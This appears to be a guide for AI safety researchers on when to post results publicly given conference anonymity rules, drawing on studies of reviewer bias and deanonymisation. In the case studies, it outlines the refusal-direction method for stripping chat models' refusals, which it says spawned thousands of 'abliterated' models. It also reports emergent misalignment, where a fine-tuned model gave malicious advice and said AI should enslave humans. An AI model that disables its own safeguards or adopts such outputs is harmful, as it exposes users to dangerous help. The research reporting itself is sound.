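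The suspicion will sometimes be correct, since a detailed post is easy to copy. NeurIPS gives extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous work, to catch plagiarism and missing credit. A signed and dated post helps its author show that she did the work first. It would be wrong to tell reviewers to ignore every match, although ICLR recommends that reviewers disregard any version of the paper they see on arXiv.

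The reviewer should raise the matter privately to avoid naming the author to the rest of the panel. NeurIPS tells reviewers to take suspected plagiarism to the area chair, and ICLR asks for a confidential comment to the area chair, the senior area chair or the program chairs. Under ICML's instructions, reviewers report possible grounds for rejection to the area chair, who can flag the paper for an integrity review by the program chairs.

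Someone who can see the submission's author list then has to compare it with the name on the post. ICLR does not show authors' identities to its area chairs, so an area chair there has to ask someone more senior. If the names match, the author has reused her own text from a source that the dual-submission rules allow, and the review can continue. The area chair can tell the reviewer that the overlap is not a problem and ask the reviewer to judge the paper on its merits. Even that reply will probably let the reviewer infer who wrote the paper, but the other reviewers need not find out.

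Pseudonymous posts are harder to resolve because the username will not match a name in the author list. The chairs would have to ask the authors confidentially whether the account is theirs, and might want proof that they control it. Authors who post under a pseudonym can prepare by keeping drafts and dated files.

A mistaken finding of plagiarism would seriously harm an author. NeurIPS can reject all of the author's papers, inform the author's institution and share the author's identity with other conferences. The accused authors can respond before the program chairs decide, but NeurIPS warns that time is short and that the decision is final. An author who expects a reviewer to find the post can therefore write to the area chair as soon as the question comes up, in a comment the reviewers cannot see.

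## Does public posting reveal authors and change decisions?

Posting a paper publicly lets some reviewers learn who wrote it, and experiments have found that reviewers give higher scores to famous authors and leading institutions when they can see the names. There is much weaker evidence that posting changes which papers get accepted. The most careful estimate, from ICLR, is that the effect is small and possibly zero.

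For a forum post to change a decision, a reviewer has to come across it, connect it with the anonymous paper and learn the authors' names. The reviewer then has to change their score because of those names, by enough to change the outcome. Researchers have studied most of these steps separately, nearly always with arXiv preprints rather than forum posts.

### How often reviewers see or look for a posted paper

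Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at two 2021 conferences, ICML (5,361 submissions and 4,699 reviewers) and EC, a conference on economics and computation (498 submissions and 190 reviewers). At each conference, authors had posted a little over a third of the papers online before review ended.

ICML reviewers reported on the review form whether they had already seen the paper outside of reviewing. For papers on arXiv, they said yes in 635 of 7,594 cases, or 8.4%. At EC, Rastogi and colleagues asked reviewers whether they had seen posted papers that matched their interests but were assigned to others. The reviewers said yes in 92 of 449 cases, or 20.5%. The researchers suggest that the EC figure is higher because the community is smaller and more tightly connected. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since ICML reviewers had to answer the question and only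 56% of EC reviewers answered it.

At ICML, posting earlier made little difference to whether reviewers had seen a paper. They had seen 8.1% of papers posted in the last month before the deadline and 8.6% of those posted before that. Prestige mattered slightly more, as reviewers had seen 10.9% of papers from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7.2% of the rest.

In a separate anonymous survey, 269 of 753 ICML respondents (36%) and 41 of 97 EC respondents (42%) said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. The question excluded papers they had found by accident while looking for related work.

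The 36% is the share of respondents who searched for at least one of their several assigned papers, not the share of papers searched for. The true share of reviewers who searched could be higher, because only 16% of ICML's reviewers replied and those who had searched may have been less willing to take part. Neither conference had a clearly stated policy on searching at the time, according to Rastogi and colleagues. NeurIPS and ICML now tell reviewers not to search, so the rate may have fallen since.

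### Identifying authors without a post

Keeping a result off the forums does not guarantee anonymity, because a reviewer may recognise the authors from the paper itself, though most reviewers don't seem to. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) reports on ITCS 2023, a theoretical computer science conference that let authors post their papers freely. Program committee members said they had no idea who the authors were in 67% of their reviews, had a reasonable guess in 13%, and knew in 20%. Outside experts who reviewed for the committee said they had no idea in 54% of theirs.

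Shah also describes a study in which Le Goues and colleagues asked reviewers at three conferences to guess who wrote the papers. Reviewers offered no guess in 70% to 86% of reviews, though some may have had a guess they didn't share. When they did guess, they named at least one author correctly 72% to 85% of the time.

Software can identify authors on a much larger scale. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on the text of papers and the names in their bibliographies. The network attributed up to 73% of papers correctly in sets with as many as 2,000 possible authors.

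A reviewer with no special software can also use a general-purpose language model to guess who wrote a paper. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models only a paper's title and abstract and a list of five researchers in the field, one of whom had written it. They used papers published after the models' training, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The better of the two main models, Qwen2.5-72B, ranked the real author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, did so 11% of the time.

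Gloire and Mitra describe this as a nearly fourfold improvement over the human result, but that result is strangely low, since random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Chance is a safer baseline, and the model was right roughly twice as often as chance. The test also assumes that the reviewer can supply a shortlist that includes the right person, which is realistic in a subfield with a handful of active groups but much less so in a large one. However, the models are several generations old, so a reviewer could probably do better today.

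A public post makes authors easier to identify. A reviewer who asks a model with web search for work related to a paper may find the signed post among the results.

A pseudonym offers less protection than it used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed directly identifying details, and asked an AI agent with web access to identify the person. The agent got 226 right (67%) and 25 wrong, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, at a cost of one to four dollars each. It also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work.

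The researchers point out that these Hacker News users were easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide their identity. They didn't test LessWrong accounts, but someone who has spent years writing in detail about their own research under a pseudonym has posted many details that such an agent could use to identify them.

### Do reviewers give different scores when they know the authors?

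The best-known experiment on blind review in computer science took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly divided the program committee into two groups. Only one group could see authors' names and affiliations when bidding for papers and reviewing them. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

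The researchers measured each paper's quality by the scores from reviewers who could not see the names. They then tested whether names and affiliations helped predict the scores from reviewers who could see them, after controlling for that quality. The odds of a positive score were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for papers from a top university, and 2.10 times as high for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper had a 25% chance of a positive score without these advantages, a famous author would raise it to about 35% and an affiliation with one of those companies to about 41%.

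These effects are large, but there are reasons for caution. The reviewers who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured leading institutions when they bid. Because the two groups chose papers on different grounds, some of the gap may come from who reviewed each paper. Shah notes that later researchers raised concerns about the experiment's design and statistical methods. The experiment also ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it measured scores, not acceptances.

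It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to AI safety. Tomkins and colleagues counted authors as famous if they had at least 100 publications and three earlier WSDM papers. Someone well known only on LessWrong would not have qualified, and a reviewer from outside the forums might not recognise the name.

Experiments in other fields also suggest that reputation matters, but its effect varies. In one described by Tomkins and colleagues, Okike and colleagues sent an orthopaedics journal's reviewers a made-up paper by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Among the 119 who finished their reviews, those who could see the names were significantly more favourable. In an older experiment with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, Rebecca Blank found that hiding names made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions,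 but authors at middle-ranking institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were.

When reviewers learn the authors' names may matter too. At ITCS 2023, reviewers saw the names only after submitting a review, and could then change it. Shah looked at 451 reviews by people who had not yet seen the other reviewers' opinions. The overall score changed in only 32 of them (7.1%), and the changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions. External reviewers who already knew who the authors were changed their scores about as often as those who did not.

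With only 32 changes, Shah could easily have missed a modest bias. Still, the result somewhat supports ICML's request that reviewers read a paper before searching for related research.

The most recent evidence comes from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conferences on natural language processing. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) analysed 1,923 reviews from late 2023 to mid-2025. For papers from the 50 institutions that publish most, reviewers who said they knew the authors gave an average score of 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.21 from those who didn't. It found no significant difference in scores for papers from other institutions.

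Pranav and colleagues conclude that recognition inflates scores for papers from elite institutions. They argue that including only accepted papers controls for quality, but accepted papers range from borderline to outstanding. Reviewers are more likely to have heard about an outstanding paper, so some of the score gap may reflect differences in quality. Their finding fits the WSDM experiment but is weaker evidence, because they did not randomize which reviewers would know the authors.

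### Why a higher acceptance rate does not prove bias

Papers that authors post early are more likely to be accepted, but this doesn't show that reviewers were swayed by seeing the authors' names. Authors may choose to post the work they are most confident about. Researchers at prestigious institutions post more often, and their papers might do well anyway. Readers may also spot mistakes in a public version, which the authors can fix before they submit.

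Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations using ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022. They matched each of 1,486 papers that had appeared on arXiv before the reviewing deadline with a paper that had not, using 18 features that included topic, length, the authors' citation counts and the rank of their institutions. Early posting was associated with a chance of acceptance roughly 10 percentage points higher.

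However, the early-posted papers also gathered about twice as many citations over three years as their matches. This suggests that they differed in quality or appeal in ways that the 18 features did not capture. The researchers therefore used citations to correct for the difference. They calculated

effect of posting = (A₁ − C₁) − (A₀ − C₀),

where A is the share of papers accepted, C is the share that became highly cited, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for papers posted early and papers not posted early. To take made-up numbers, suppose ICLR accepted 40% of the early-posted papers and 30% of the others, a gap of 10 points. If 32% of the early-posted papers and 24% of the others became highly cited, 8 points of that gap would be put down to quality, leaving an effect of 2 points.

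Elazar and colleagues tried nine definitions of "highly cited", using three citation thresholds over one, two or three years. The estimated effect was below 4 points in seven of the nine, and not statistically significant in four. The two definitions they considered strongest gave −2.6 and +2.2 points, neither significant.

The method assumes that quality affects acceptance and citations to a similar degree, and that early posting does not itself attract more citations over the same length of time. The second assumption is easy to doubt, since early posting could make a paper better known. If that leads to more citations, the correction removes part of the real effect. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption with their data, and call for a randomised trial.

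They also looked at whether posting helps prestigious authors more. In one set of estimates, before the citation correction, the gain was 2.4 points for the ten top-ranked institutions, 12.1 for those ranked 11 to 100, and 12.2 for the rest. Prestige bias would produce the opposite pattern. However, the margins of error overlap, so the data do not show that lesser-known authors gain more, and the analysis could have missed a moderate advantage for famous ones.

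The ICML 2021 data also suggest that prestigious institutions did not do well mainly because reviewers found their names online. If that were the main reason, the link between prestige and acceptance should be stronger among posted papers, but Rastogi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 for papers that authors had posted and 0.16 for those they had not. This comparison isn't conclusive either, since authors chose which papers to post.

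These results conflict less with the experiments on scores than they seem to. In the WSDM experiment, every reviewer in one group saw the authors' names. But when a paper is on arXiv, most of its reviewers have probably never seen it there, so even a strong bias among the few who have would produce only a small average effect on acceptance.

### What happened when ACL and CVPR restricted posting

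From 2018, ACL tried to prevent the problem by setting an "anonymity period" for its conferences. The period ran from one month before the submission deadline until the authors received a decision or withdrew the paper. During that time, authors could not post a signed version online or update an existing one. They could submit a paper they had posted before the period began, but they had to tell the program chairs about it, and ACL asked them not to advertise it.

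These rules would almost certainly have covered forum posts. ACL defined a preprint as any non-refereed paper posted online, and two documents counted as versions of the same paper if they had essentially the same scientific content, even if their titles, structure and length differed. A researcher who wrote up her results on LessWrong two weeks before an ACL deadline would therefore have taken a serious risk, though NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML allow such a post.

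ACL dropped the anonymity period in early 2024. Authors may now post and discuss preprints under their own names at any time, although submissions are still anonymous. In return, ACL said it would give priority to reviews from people who do not know the authors' identities, and warned that such reviewers would be harder to find for widely shared work. Its conferences also planned awards for work that authors had not publicised.

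Pranav and colleagues tracked arXiv posting among 46,923 papers that ACL venues published between 2019 and 2025. The share posted before submission rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. In 2019, the top 50 institutions and those ranked below 250th posted at almost the same rate, just under 8%. By 2025, the rate was 52.2% for the top 50 and 35.8% for those ranked below 250th.

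Pranav and colleagues also surveyed 75 people in the field and interviewed 14. Nearly half of those surveyed thought posting preprints made no difference to the reviews of their own papers, and 20% thought it affected acceptance. Yet 76% agreed that preprints benefit authors at well-resourced institutions more than others. The researchers conclude that the anonymity period was largely ineffective, and they found no evidence that it had protected under-represented researchers.

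That conclusion is stronger than their data allow. Most of the reviews they analysed were written after ACL dropped the rule, and they did not compare scores or acceptance rates with and without it. They found that recognition goes with higher scores only at elite institutions, which if anything suggests that a working ban would help everyone else. The better-supported criticism is that the ban was easy to avoid. One graduate student pointed out that researchers at well-resourced institutions could finish a paper early and post it before the period began.

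Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2022 that CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, had instead banned authors from advertising their submissions on social media over a similar period. They did not measure the ban's effect. Such a rule is awkward for authors who post on forums, since posting is itself publicity. Rastogi and colleagues suggest a milder rule requiring authors to submit the paper with a different title and a reworded abstract from those of the public version.

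### Do bans hurt early-career researchers?

Critics of ACL's rule argued that it did the most harm to early-career researchers. A doctoral student applying for jobs may need to show a result now, and a ban can stop her for months. If another group posts the same finding in the meantime, she may lose the credit. An established professor can wait more easily. Some of the people Pranav and colleagues interviewed made the same point about researchers outside the main centres, who rely on visible work to find collaborators.

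Supporters of anonymity reply that a student with an unfamiliar name has the most to lose if reviewers can see who wrote the paper. They also doubt that being allowed to post does much for people without an audience. A participant in West Africa described a race for visibility in which those who already have a platform pull further ahead. In the survey, 7 of the 12 respondents from countries that publish little in the field did not promote their work, compared with 5 of the 48 from the countries that publish most.

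Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different benefits. Posting can help a student get a job or establish that she had a result first, even if it slightly lowers her chance of acceptance at one conference. The survey gives little support to the fear that posting usually lowers that chance. Among respondents from the lowest-ranked group of institutions, 30% thought preprints helped their papers and 15% thought they hurt. This is weak evidence, because the group had only about 20 people and there is no way to check their impressions.

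A ban on posting also harms some fields more than others. Much of the discussion in AI safety takes place on forums, so authors who could not post throughout review would be cut off from many of the people best placed to use or criticise their results.

### The OpenReview leak of November 2025

Authors can also lose their anonymity through no action of their own, as happened in the OpenReview leak during the ICLR 2026 discussion phase. ICLR learned of the flaw behind the leak on 27 November 2025 (ICLR, 2025). Wang and Luo (2026) report in *ECHO* that the leak affected more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, or about 45% of the conference. According to NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, it exposed people involved in reviewing for many AI conferences.

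The flaw had entered the system about three weeks earlier, at the start of the discussion phase, so ICLR went back to the scores from before that phase. Many of the threats and attempts at collusion came from outside the ICLR community. Where members were responsible, ICLR banned them and rejected their papers.

ACL warned that anyone who used or shared the data could face desk rejection and a multi-year ban. ICML doubled its donation to OpenReview to pay for more staff, better security audits and rewards for people who report flaws.

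The leak affected authors whether or not they had posted their work. Even a researcher who had kept a result off LessWrong to stay anonymous could suddenly be identified.

Public posts can create a risk for reviewers too. Since many reviewers are also authors, Wang and Luo tested whether software could match an anonymous review to its writer's own submission. They removed the names from 298 reviews on F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers sign their reviews. Their method compared each review with a median of 414 papers and the authors' responses to their own reviewers. It ranked the right paper first 34.6% of the time, and 56.4% with a stronger language model.

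At a double-blind conference, a match like this would normally lead only to another anonymous paper. If the reviewer has also posted a signed version of that paper on a forum, the match can identify the reviewer, or at least narrow the candidates to a few co-authors. The risk is greatest at ICLR, because its review process is public. Wang and Luo didn't test their method on machine learning conferences, so its accuracy there is unknown.

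### How exposed is a forum post in a small field?

None of these studies measured forum posts separately. At ICML, Rastogi and colleagues counted a paper as posted only if it was on arXiv, so they left out results that had appeared only on LessWrong. The closest evidence is from the survey by Pranav and colleagues, who grouped safety and alignment with a few other research areas. In that group, 22% of respondents said they promoted their work before submission, compared with 7% in translation, multilingual and low-resource research. Both percentages represent only a few people, and the question covered all kinds of promotion.

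If each reviewer independently has a chance p of having seen a post, the chance that at least one of three reviewers has seen it is 1 − (1 − p)³. The table applies this formula to the two conferences that Rastogi and colleagues studied and to an imagined small field. The one-in-three figure is an illustration, not a measurement.

| | Chance that one reviewer has seen the work | Chance that at least one of three has |
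|---|---|---|
| ICML 2021, papers on arXiv | 8.4% | 23% |
| EC 2021, papers online | 20.5% | 50% |
| Illustration: small field, widely read post | 33.3% | 70% |

The ICML result is close to a figure Shah cites for NeurIPS 2019, where 21% of the papers on arXiv had been seen by at least one reviewer. That suggests the calculation is reasonable for a large conference.

Treating reviewers as independent probably overstates the risk for a typical forum post, because popular posts reach many people in a field and obscure ones reach almost nobody. Suppose half of all posts reach two-thirds of the possible reviewers and the other half reach none. The average reviewer still has a one-in-three chance of having seen a given post, but the chance that at least one of three reviewers has seen it falls from 70% to 48%. The conference may also assign a safety paper to reviewers who work on language models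 more generally and never read the forums, which would lower the risk further.

Even in the 70% case, the three reviewers would rarely all know who the authors are. There is a 44% chance that exactly one has seen the post, a 22% chance that two have, and a 4% chance that all three have. If one reviewer raises a score by a point because of an author's name, the average score rises by a third of a point. That could matter for a borderline paper but would seldom get a weak one accepted.

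A reviewer who has seen a forum post may know who wrote the paper, and may also have learned from the votes and comments that readers admired the result or that someone found a serious flaw in it. In the ACL survey, 14.5% of respondents said that preprints had exposed them to praise on social media for a paper they were reviewing, and 9.2% had come across criticism. Such reactions can influence a review even if the post is pseudonymous. That influence isn't always unfair, since a commenter may have found a real error that the reviewers would otherwise have missed.

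## When do safety researchers post, and what does waiting cost?

NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML let authors post a result under their own names at any time. Waiting for a decision better protects their anonymity, but an author who submitted to NeurIPS in May 2026 and stays silent through rejections there and at ICLR will have waited 224 days. Two groups with influential safety results didn't wait. One posted on LessWrong before finishing its paper, and the other posted while ICML was reviewing its paper. There are very few public accounts of safety researchers holding back a post for a conference.

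### Four times to post

| When the authors post | Rule to watch | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well before submission | The paper must not present the post as the authors' own | Comments arrive in time to improve the paper, and the result has an early date | Others can overtake unfinished work |
| At submission | As above, and ICML's ban on naming the conference begins | Others can use the finished result months earlier | Reviewers may see the post just before they bid on papers |
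| During review | ICML forbids naming the conference, and NeurIPS warns against "aggressive advertising" | Some or all reviewers may already have written their reports | A rival may post first |
| After the decision | None at NeurIPS or ICML, while ICLR releases the names itself | The authors keep more of their anonymity and can name the conference | The delay grows with each rejection |

Comments are most useful while the authors can still change the paper. NeurIPS doesn't allow changes during review, so a reader who spots a mistake after the deadline can help only with a later version. ICLR lets authors upload revisions during the public discussion and allows a tenth page for new results. Reviewers may ignore changes that differ too much from the original, though. Authors who post on the day of the ICLR 2027 deadline have 54 days to collect comments before the discussion closes.

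An early post also protects an author's claim to a result, especially if the author has to resubmit. Suppose an author submits to NeurIPS in May without posting, and a rival posts the same finding in July. NeurIPS reviewers should not hold the rival's post against the paper. But if NeurIPS rejects it and the author tries ICML in January, the July post will be too old to count as concurrent, assuming ICML keeps its two-month window. The author would then have to discuss the rival's work without the public evidence of having had the result first that a signed post in May would have provided.

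Authors who want anonymity but can't wait for the decision can compromise by posting just after reviews are due. NeurIPS reviewers had until 25 June 2026 to write their reports. An author who posted on 26 June would have waited 51 days instead of 141, and most reviewers would have scored the paper before they could see the post. Reviewers can still change their scores during the discussion, but at ITCS 2023 few did so after learning who the authors were. ICLR releases its reviews 41 days after the paper deadline, halfway to the decision, so posting then would halve the wait. This approach works less well if a reviewer is late or the area chair has to recruit a replacement.

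Waiting also hides less at ICLR, where reviews become public on 5 November. After that, an author who has waited to post is withholding little more than a name, which ICLR releases with the decision. The ICLR chairs defend releasing names by arguing that authors who ask others to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to put their names to it, whatever the outcome.

ICLR's one-paper limit for newcomers prevents some teams from submitting everything they have ready. The chairs acknowledged that the limit would constrain junior researchers with a backlog of good papers. These teams can still post a second result on a forum while they look for another venue.

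### What two rejections cost

The first deadline and notification dates in this calendar come from NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, and the rest come from ICLR and ICML.

| Date | Event | Days since the NeurIPS deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | NeurIPS papers due | 0 |
| 24 September 2026 | NeurIPS decisions | 141 |
| 25 September 2026 | ICLR papers due | 142 |
| 5 November 2026 | ICLR releases reviews | 183 |
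| 16 December 2026 | ICLR decisions and authors' names | 224 |
| 22 January 2027 | ICML papers due | 261 |
| 3 May 2027 | ICML decisions | 362 |

An author who stays silent until the second rejection therefore waits 224 days. If the author then submits to ICML, the third decision comes in May, almost exactly a year after the first submission. The paper will have been public on OpenReview under the author's name since December, so staying silent until May would only mean not telling anyone about it.

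A paper rejected from NeurIPS can go straight to ICLR only because ICLR moved its dates. An earlier version of the ICLR author guidelines set the paper deadline for 16 September and decisions for 9 December. ICLR's home page and call for papers now give 25 September and 16 December. The earlier deadline fell eight days before the NeurIPS decisions, so authors would have had to withdraw from NeurIPS to enter ICLR, or wait for ICML in January. For those who waited, a second rejection would have come after 362 days instead of 224.

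The previous round was no faster. ICLR's paper deadline was 24 September 2025, and its decisions were due on 22 January 2026. ICML's deadline was six days after that, with decisions due on 30 April, and the NeurIPS deadline was six days after ICML's decisions. A paper rejected by ICLR and ICML and then submitted to NeurIPS would have received its third decision on 24 September 2026, a year after the first deadline.

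Papers are often rejected twice. If their decisions were independent, NeurIPS and ICLR would both reject a paper about 55% of the time at their latest acceptance rates (24.5% and 27.4%). The figure falls to about 46% if we count only the papers on which ICLR made a decision. The decisions aren't independent, since a paper with a serious weakness may be rejected repeatedly, but authors may also use the first reviews to improve it.

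On the same assumptions, an author who stays silent until acceptance or the second decision waits an average of 204 days:

0.245 × 141 + 0.755 × 224 ≈ 204.

An author who posts after the first decision, whether acceptance or rejection, waits 141 days. Deciding in advance to post after one rejection would therefore save about nine weeks on average.

These delays matter more as research speeds up. In its 2027 call, ICLR told experienced authors that the kind of project they would have submitted five years ago might now take them half as long. If a project that used to take eight months now takes four, a rival who had the same idea on the day of the NeurIPS deadline could finish it and post the result before the first author received a decision.

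AI companies also replace their leading models every few months. If a new generation arrives every four months, a 224-day wait spans nearly two generations. That delay can make a safety test of a particular model much less useful, though it hardly affects a mathematical proof. By the time developers read about a model's flaw, they may have stopped offering that model, and someone will have to repeat the test to find out whether newer models share the flaw.

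Waiting can help if a result is wrong, because the authors may find the error before others build on it. They can also reduce the risk of posting a mistake by asking a few colleagues to check a draft first.

### The refusal direction: a post before the paper

On 27 April 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which they called a preview of an upcoming paper. It describes a simple way to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests. They did the work through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newer safety researchers with experienced mentors.

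They gave a model harmful and harmless instructions and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Subtracting the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones gave a direction, r, that they linked to refusal. They then removed that direction from each activation x:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x),

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. With the direction removed throughout the model, it answered harmful requests that it would normally refuse. When they added the direction instead, the model refused harmless requests, such as one for a list of books on machine learning. The effect held in several families of open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

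The post described unfinished research, but it gave enough detail for others to use the method and linked to a code demonstration. Arditi and colleagues said they were making their evaluations more rigorous and had only preliminary results on how jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) relate to the refusal direction. By the time they presented the work at an ICML 2024 workshop, they had added an analysis of how certain strings of text, appended to a request, suppress this direction.

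On 28 April, within a day of posting, the authors responded to comments by adding a section on related work that separated their own contribution from what was already known. They acknowledged that an earlier paper by Zou and colleagues overlapped significantly with their results on inducing refusal, but said it had reported no results on bypassing refusal. A conference reviewer could easily have raised the overlap months later as a reason to doubt the paper's novelty.

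On 11 May, two weeks after the post, someone published an experiment that applied the method to an AI agent built on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. By day 141, the length of the NeurIPS 2026 wait, at least seven other forum posts had linked to it. One, published after five days, was about SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. Links are a crude measure because not all of these posts built on the research, but none of the writers could have drawn on the result if it had stayed private for that long.

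The authors announced the arXiv version, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), on 18 June, 52 days after the forum post. The paper later appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024. NeurIPS usually takes submissions in May, so they almost certainly posted on the forum before submitting and put the full paper online during review.

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote on LessWrong that the paper was probably one of the most influential he had supervised, with more than 400 citations, and that it had inspired research at all the leading AI companies. Its influence surprised him because the project had begun as an attempt to understand refusal in more detail, and the published finding was a fallback. Authors may therefore be poor judges of which results are worth releasing early. But the citations don't show how much of the influence came from posting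 early, since the paper would have attracted attention on its own.

Early release also helped people who wanted models without safeguards. The authors had argued that the method added no new risk, because anyone could already remove a model's safety training cheaply by training it further. Nanda later conceded that he had underestimated the demand. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had "abliterated" in their names, which refers to an adaptation of the technique. He still thought that jailbroken models would have been available without it. Waiting for a conference would only have delayed the problem, since the paper describes the same method, so authors who think a result is too dangerous to publish need a better safeguard than waiting.

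### Emergent misalignment: a post during review

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to do one narrow task badly could make it behave badly in general. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans.

They released the preprint on 24 February 2025 and posted about it on LessWrong the next day. ICML was already reviewing the paper, because its submission deadline had been 30 January (Lacoste-Julien, 2024, *ICML 2025 Call for Papers*). ICML already banned submissions from mentioning a non-anonymous version that year, so the authors could not mention the public version in their submission, even if it did not exist yet.

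People began follow-up work almost immediately. Another LessWrong user published a post about the finding on 28 February. In *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, two of the authors listed ideas for further experiments because so many people had said they wanted to do some. They invited those people to get in touch but decided not to keep a list of who was working on what, because they thought most of the problems were so open-ended that separate groups probably wouldn't duplicate each other's work.

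Co-author Owain Evans also discussed the research in a public talk on 23 April. He reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that month (Evans, 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*). ICML usually announces its decisions around the start of May, so the team probably presented this result before it knew whether the original paper had been accepted. If the team had stayed silent, other researchers would have learned later that the problem carried over to a newer model.

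By June, *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (Tennant, Timm and colleagues, 2025) had reproduced the effect in smaller open models and shown that training on dangerous medical advice could also cause it. The team did the work as their final project on an AI safety course and published the full account on LessWrong. If the original paper had first appeared after ICML's decision, they would have had only a few weeks to learn about the result and to design and run their experiments.

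Betley and colleagues also presented the work at an ICLR 2025 workshop. On 15 July, 141 days after releasing the preprint, they gave a talk on it at ICML. Their slides marked the experiments they had run since submitting the paper. An extended version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

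The two histories show that authors can publicise a safety result widely under their own names and still have the paper accepted. They don't show that posting is harmless, since both papers are well known partly because they succeeded. A paper whose reviewers were put off by a hostile comment thread would be much harder to find. It is also unclear whether any of the reviewers saw the posts.

### Why do authors hold back?

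None of the three conferences requires authors to delay posting about their results. At most, authors have to leave out the name of the conference until the decision.

Rules at other venues have delayed posting. Early posting of ACL papers nearly doubled in 2024, the year ACL dropped its ban on posting during the anonymity period. Posting was already becoming more common, but such a large jump in one year suggests that the ban had led some authors to delay posting.

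A strict venue can also delay posts by authors who haven't submitted to it. A computer scientist who blogs as a3nm argues that preprint bans can discourage posting across a whole field, because authors often have to resubmit rejected papers elsewhere and may hold back in case a later conference forbids preprints. The post cites the policy of SIGMOD 2024, a database conference, as a restrictive example. This caution makes sense for authors who expect to submit to such a venue, but not for those who plan to submit only to NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML.

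Some authors probably delay posting because they misunderstand the rules. ICML bans mentioning a non-anonymous version in the submitted paper, which is easy to mistake for a ban on posting one. A supervisor may also still be following ICML's stricter 2022 rules. Nobody has measured how common these misunderstandings are among safety researchers.

Co-authors can cause delays too, because a team usually needs everyone's agreement before it posts. The paper by Betley and colleagues had eight authors, one independent and the rest from seven organisations, including universities, non-profits and a government institute. If each member of a team that size independently had a 10% chance of wanting to wait, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. One cautious member can therefore delay everyone, perhaps because their employer has to approve the text or because they are a student worried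 about a first conference paper.

It is hard to say how often researchers delay posting. a3nm's argument is about computer science in general and describes an incentive to wait without documenting a particular delay. The lack of testimony from safety researchers doesn't mean that delays are rare, since a post held back for five months looks the same as one written five months later. Authors also have little reason to disclose that they held back a useful safety result to improve their chances at a conference.

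Once ICLR has released the authors' names, a researcher could measure the delay by matching submissions with forum posts and comparing the dates. A cluster of posts just after decision day would suggest that authors had been waiting, though only they could say whether the reason was a rule, a co-author or their own caution.

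## How does a forum post become an eligible paper?

Authors turn a forum post into a conference paper by removing everything that identifies them, adding the evidence and references that reviewers expect, and fitting the result into the conference's template. Removing the identifying details takes a few hours at most, but the additions take much longer because they often require new experiments. A paper doesn't have to be on arXiv to be eligible, but many authors also want a signed version there. arXiv's moderators have become stricter since 2025.

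### What to take out

Authors make these changes only in the paper. The post can stay online unchanged, except that they must remove any mention of the conference. Once the paper is accepted, they can restore most of what they removed from it.

| In the post | In the submission | In the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Names and employers | Only in the OpenReview form | Put back |
| Thanks to colleagues and commenters | Leave out | Put back |
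| Funder and grant number | Leave out | Put back |
| Link to the post or its comments | Leave out, and move any details reviewers need to the appendix | Add |
| Named code repository or notebook | Upload the code or link to an anonymous copy | Link to the named one |
| "As I showed last month" | Third person for separate work, otherwise cut | "As we showed" is fine |

Code can easily reveal who the authors are. ICML asks them to remove names and licences from any code they upload, since a licence often includes the owner's name. They may use an anonymous GitHub repository instead, but they have to put the link in a text file inside the uploaded zip and leave the linked branch unchanged after the deadline. Usernames also appear in file paths, saved notebook output, the commit history and the PDF's properties. Searching every file for each author's surname, username and employer will find most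 of these.

Suppose a LessWrong reader suggested in a comment on the post that a longer prompt had simply confused the model, and the authors ran an extra experiment to check. They can describe the objection and the experiment without linking to the thread, and thank the reader in the final version. If the reader designed the experiment, the team may need to offer them authorship.

### What to add

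Forum readers often know the background and can ask about anything missing, but a conference reviewer may never have read the forum or learned its vocabulary.

Posts tend to link to other posts, so the paper usually needs a new related work section covering published research on the same idea, even if that research uses different terms. The paper also needs baselines, which are results without the thing being tested or with the best existing method. The methods should be complete enough for a stranger to repeat the work, with the exact model versions, prompts, number of questions and number of runs.

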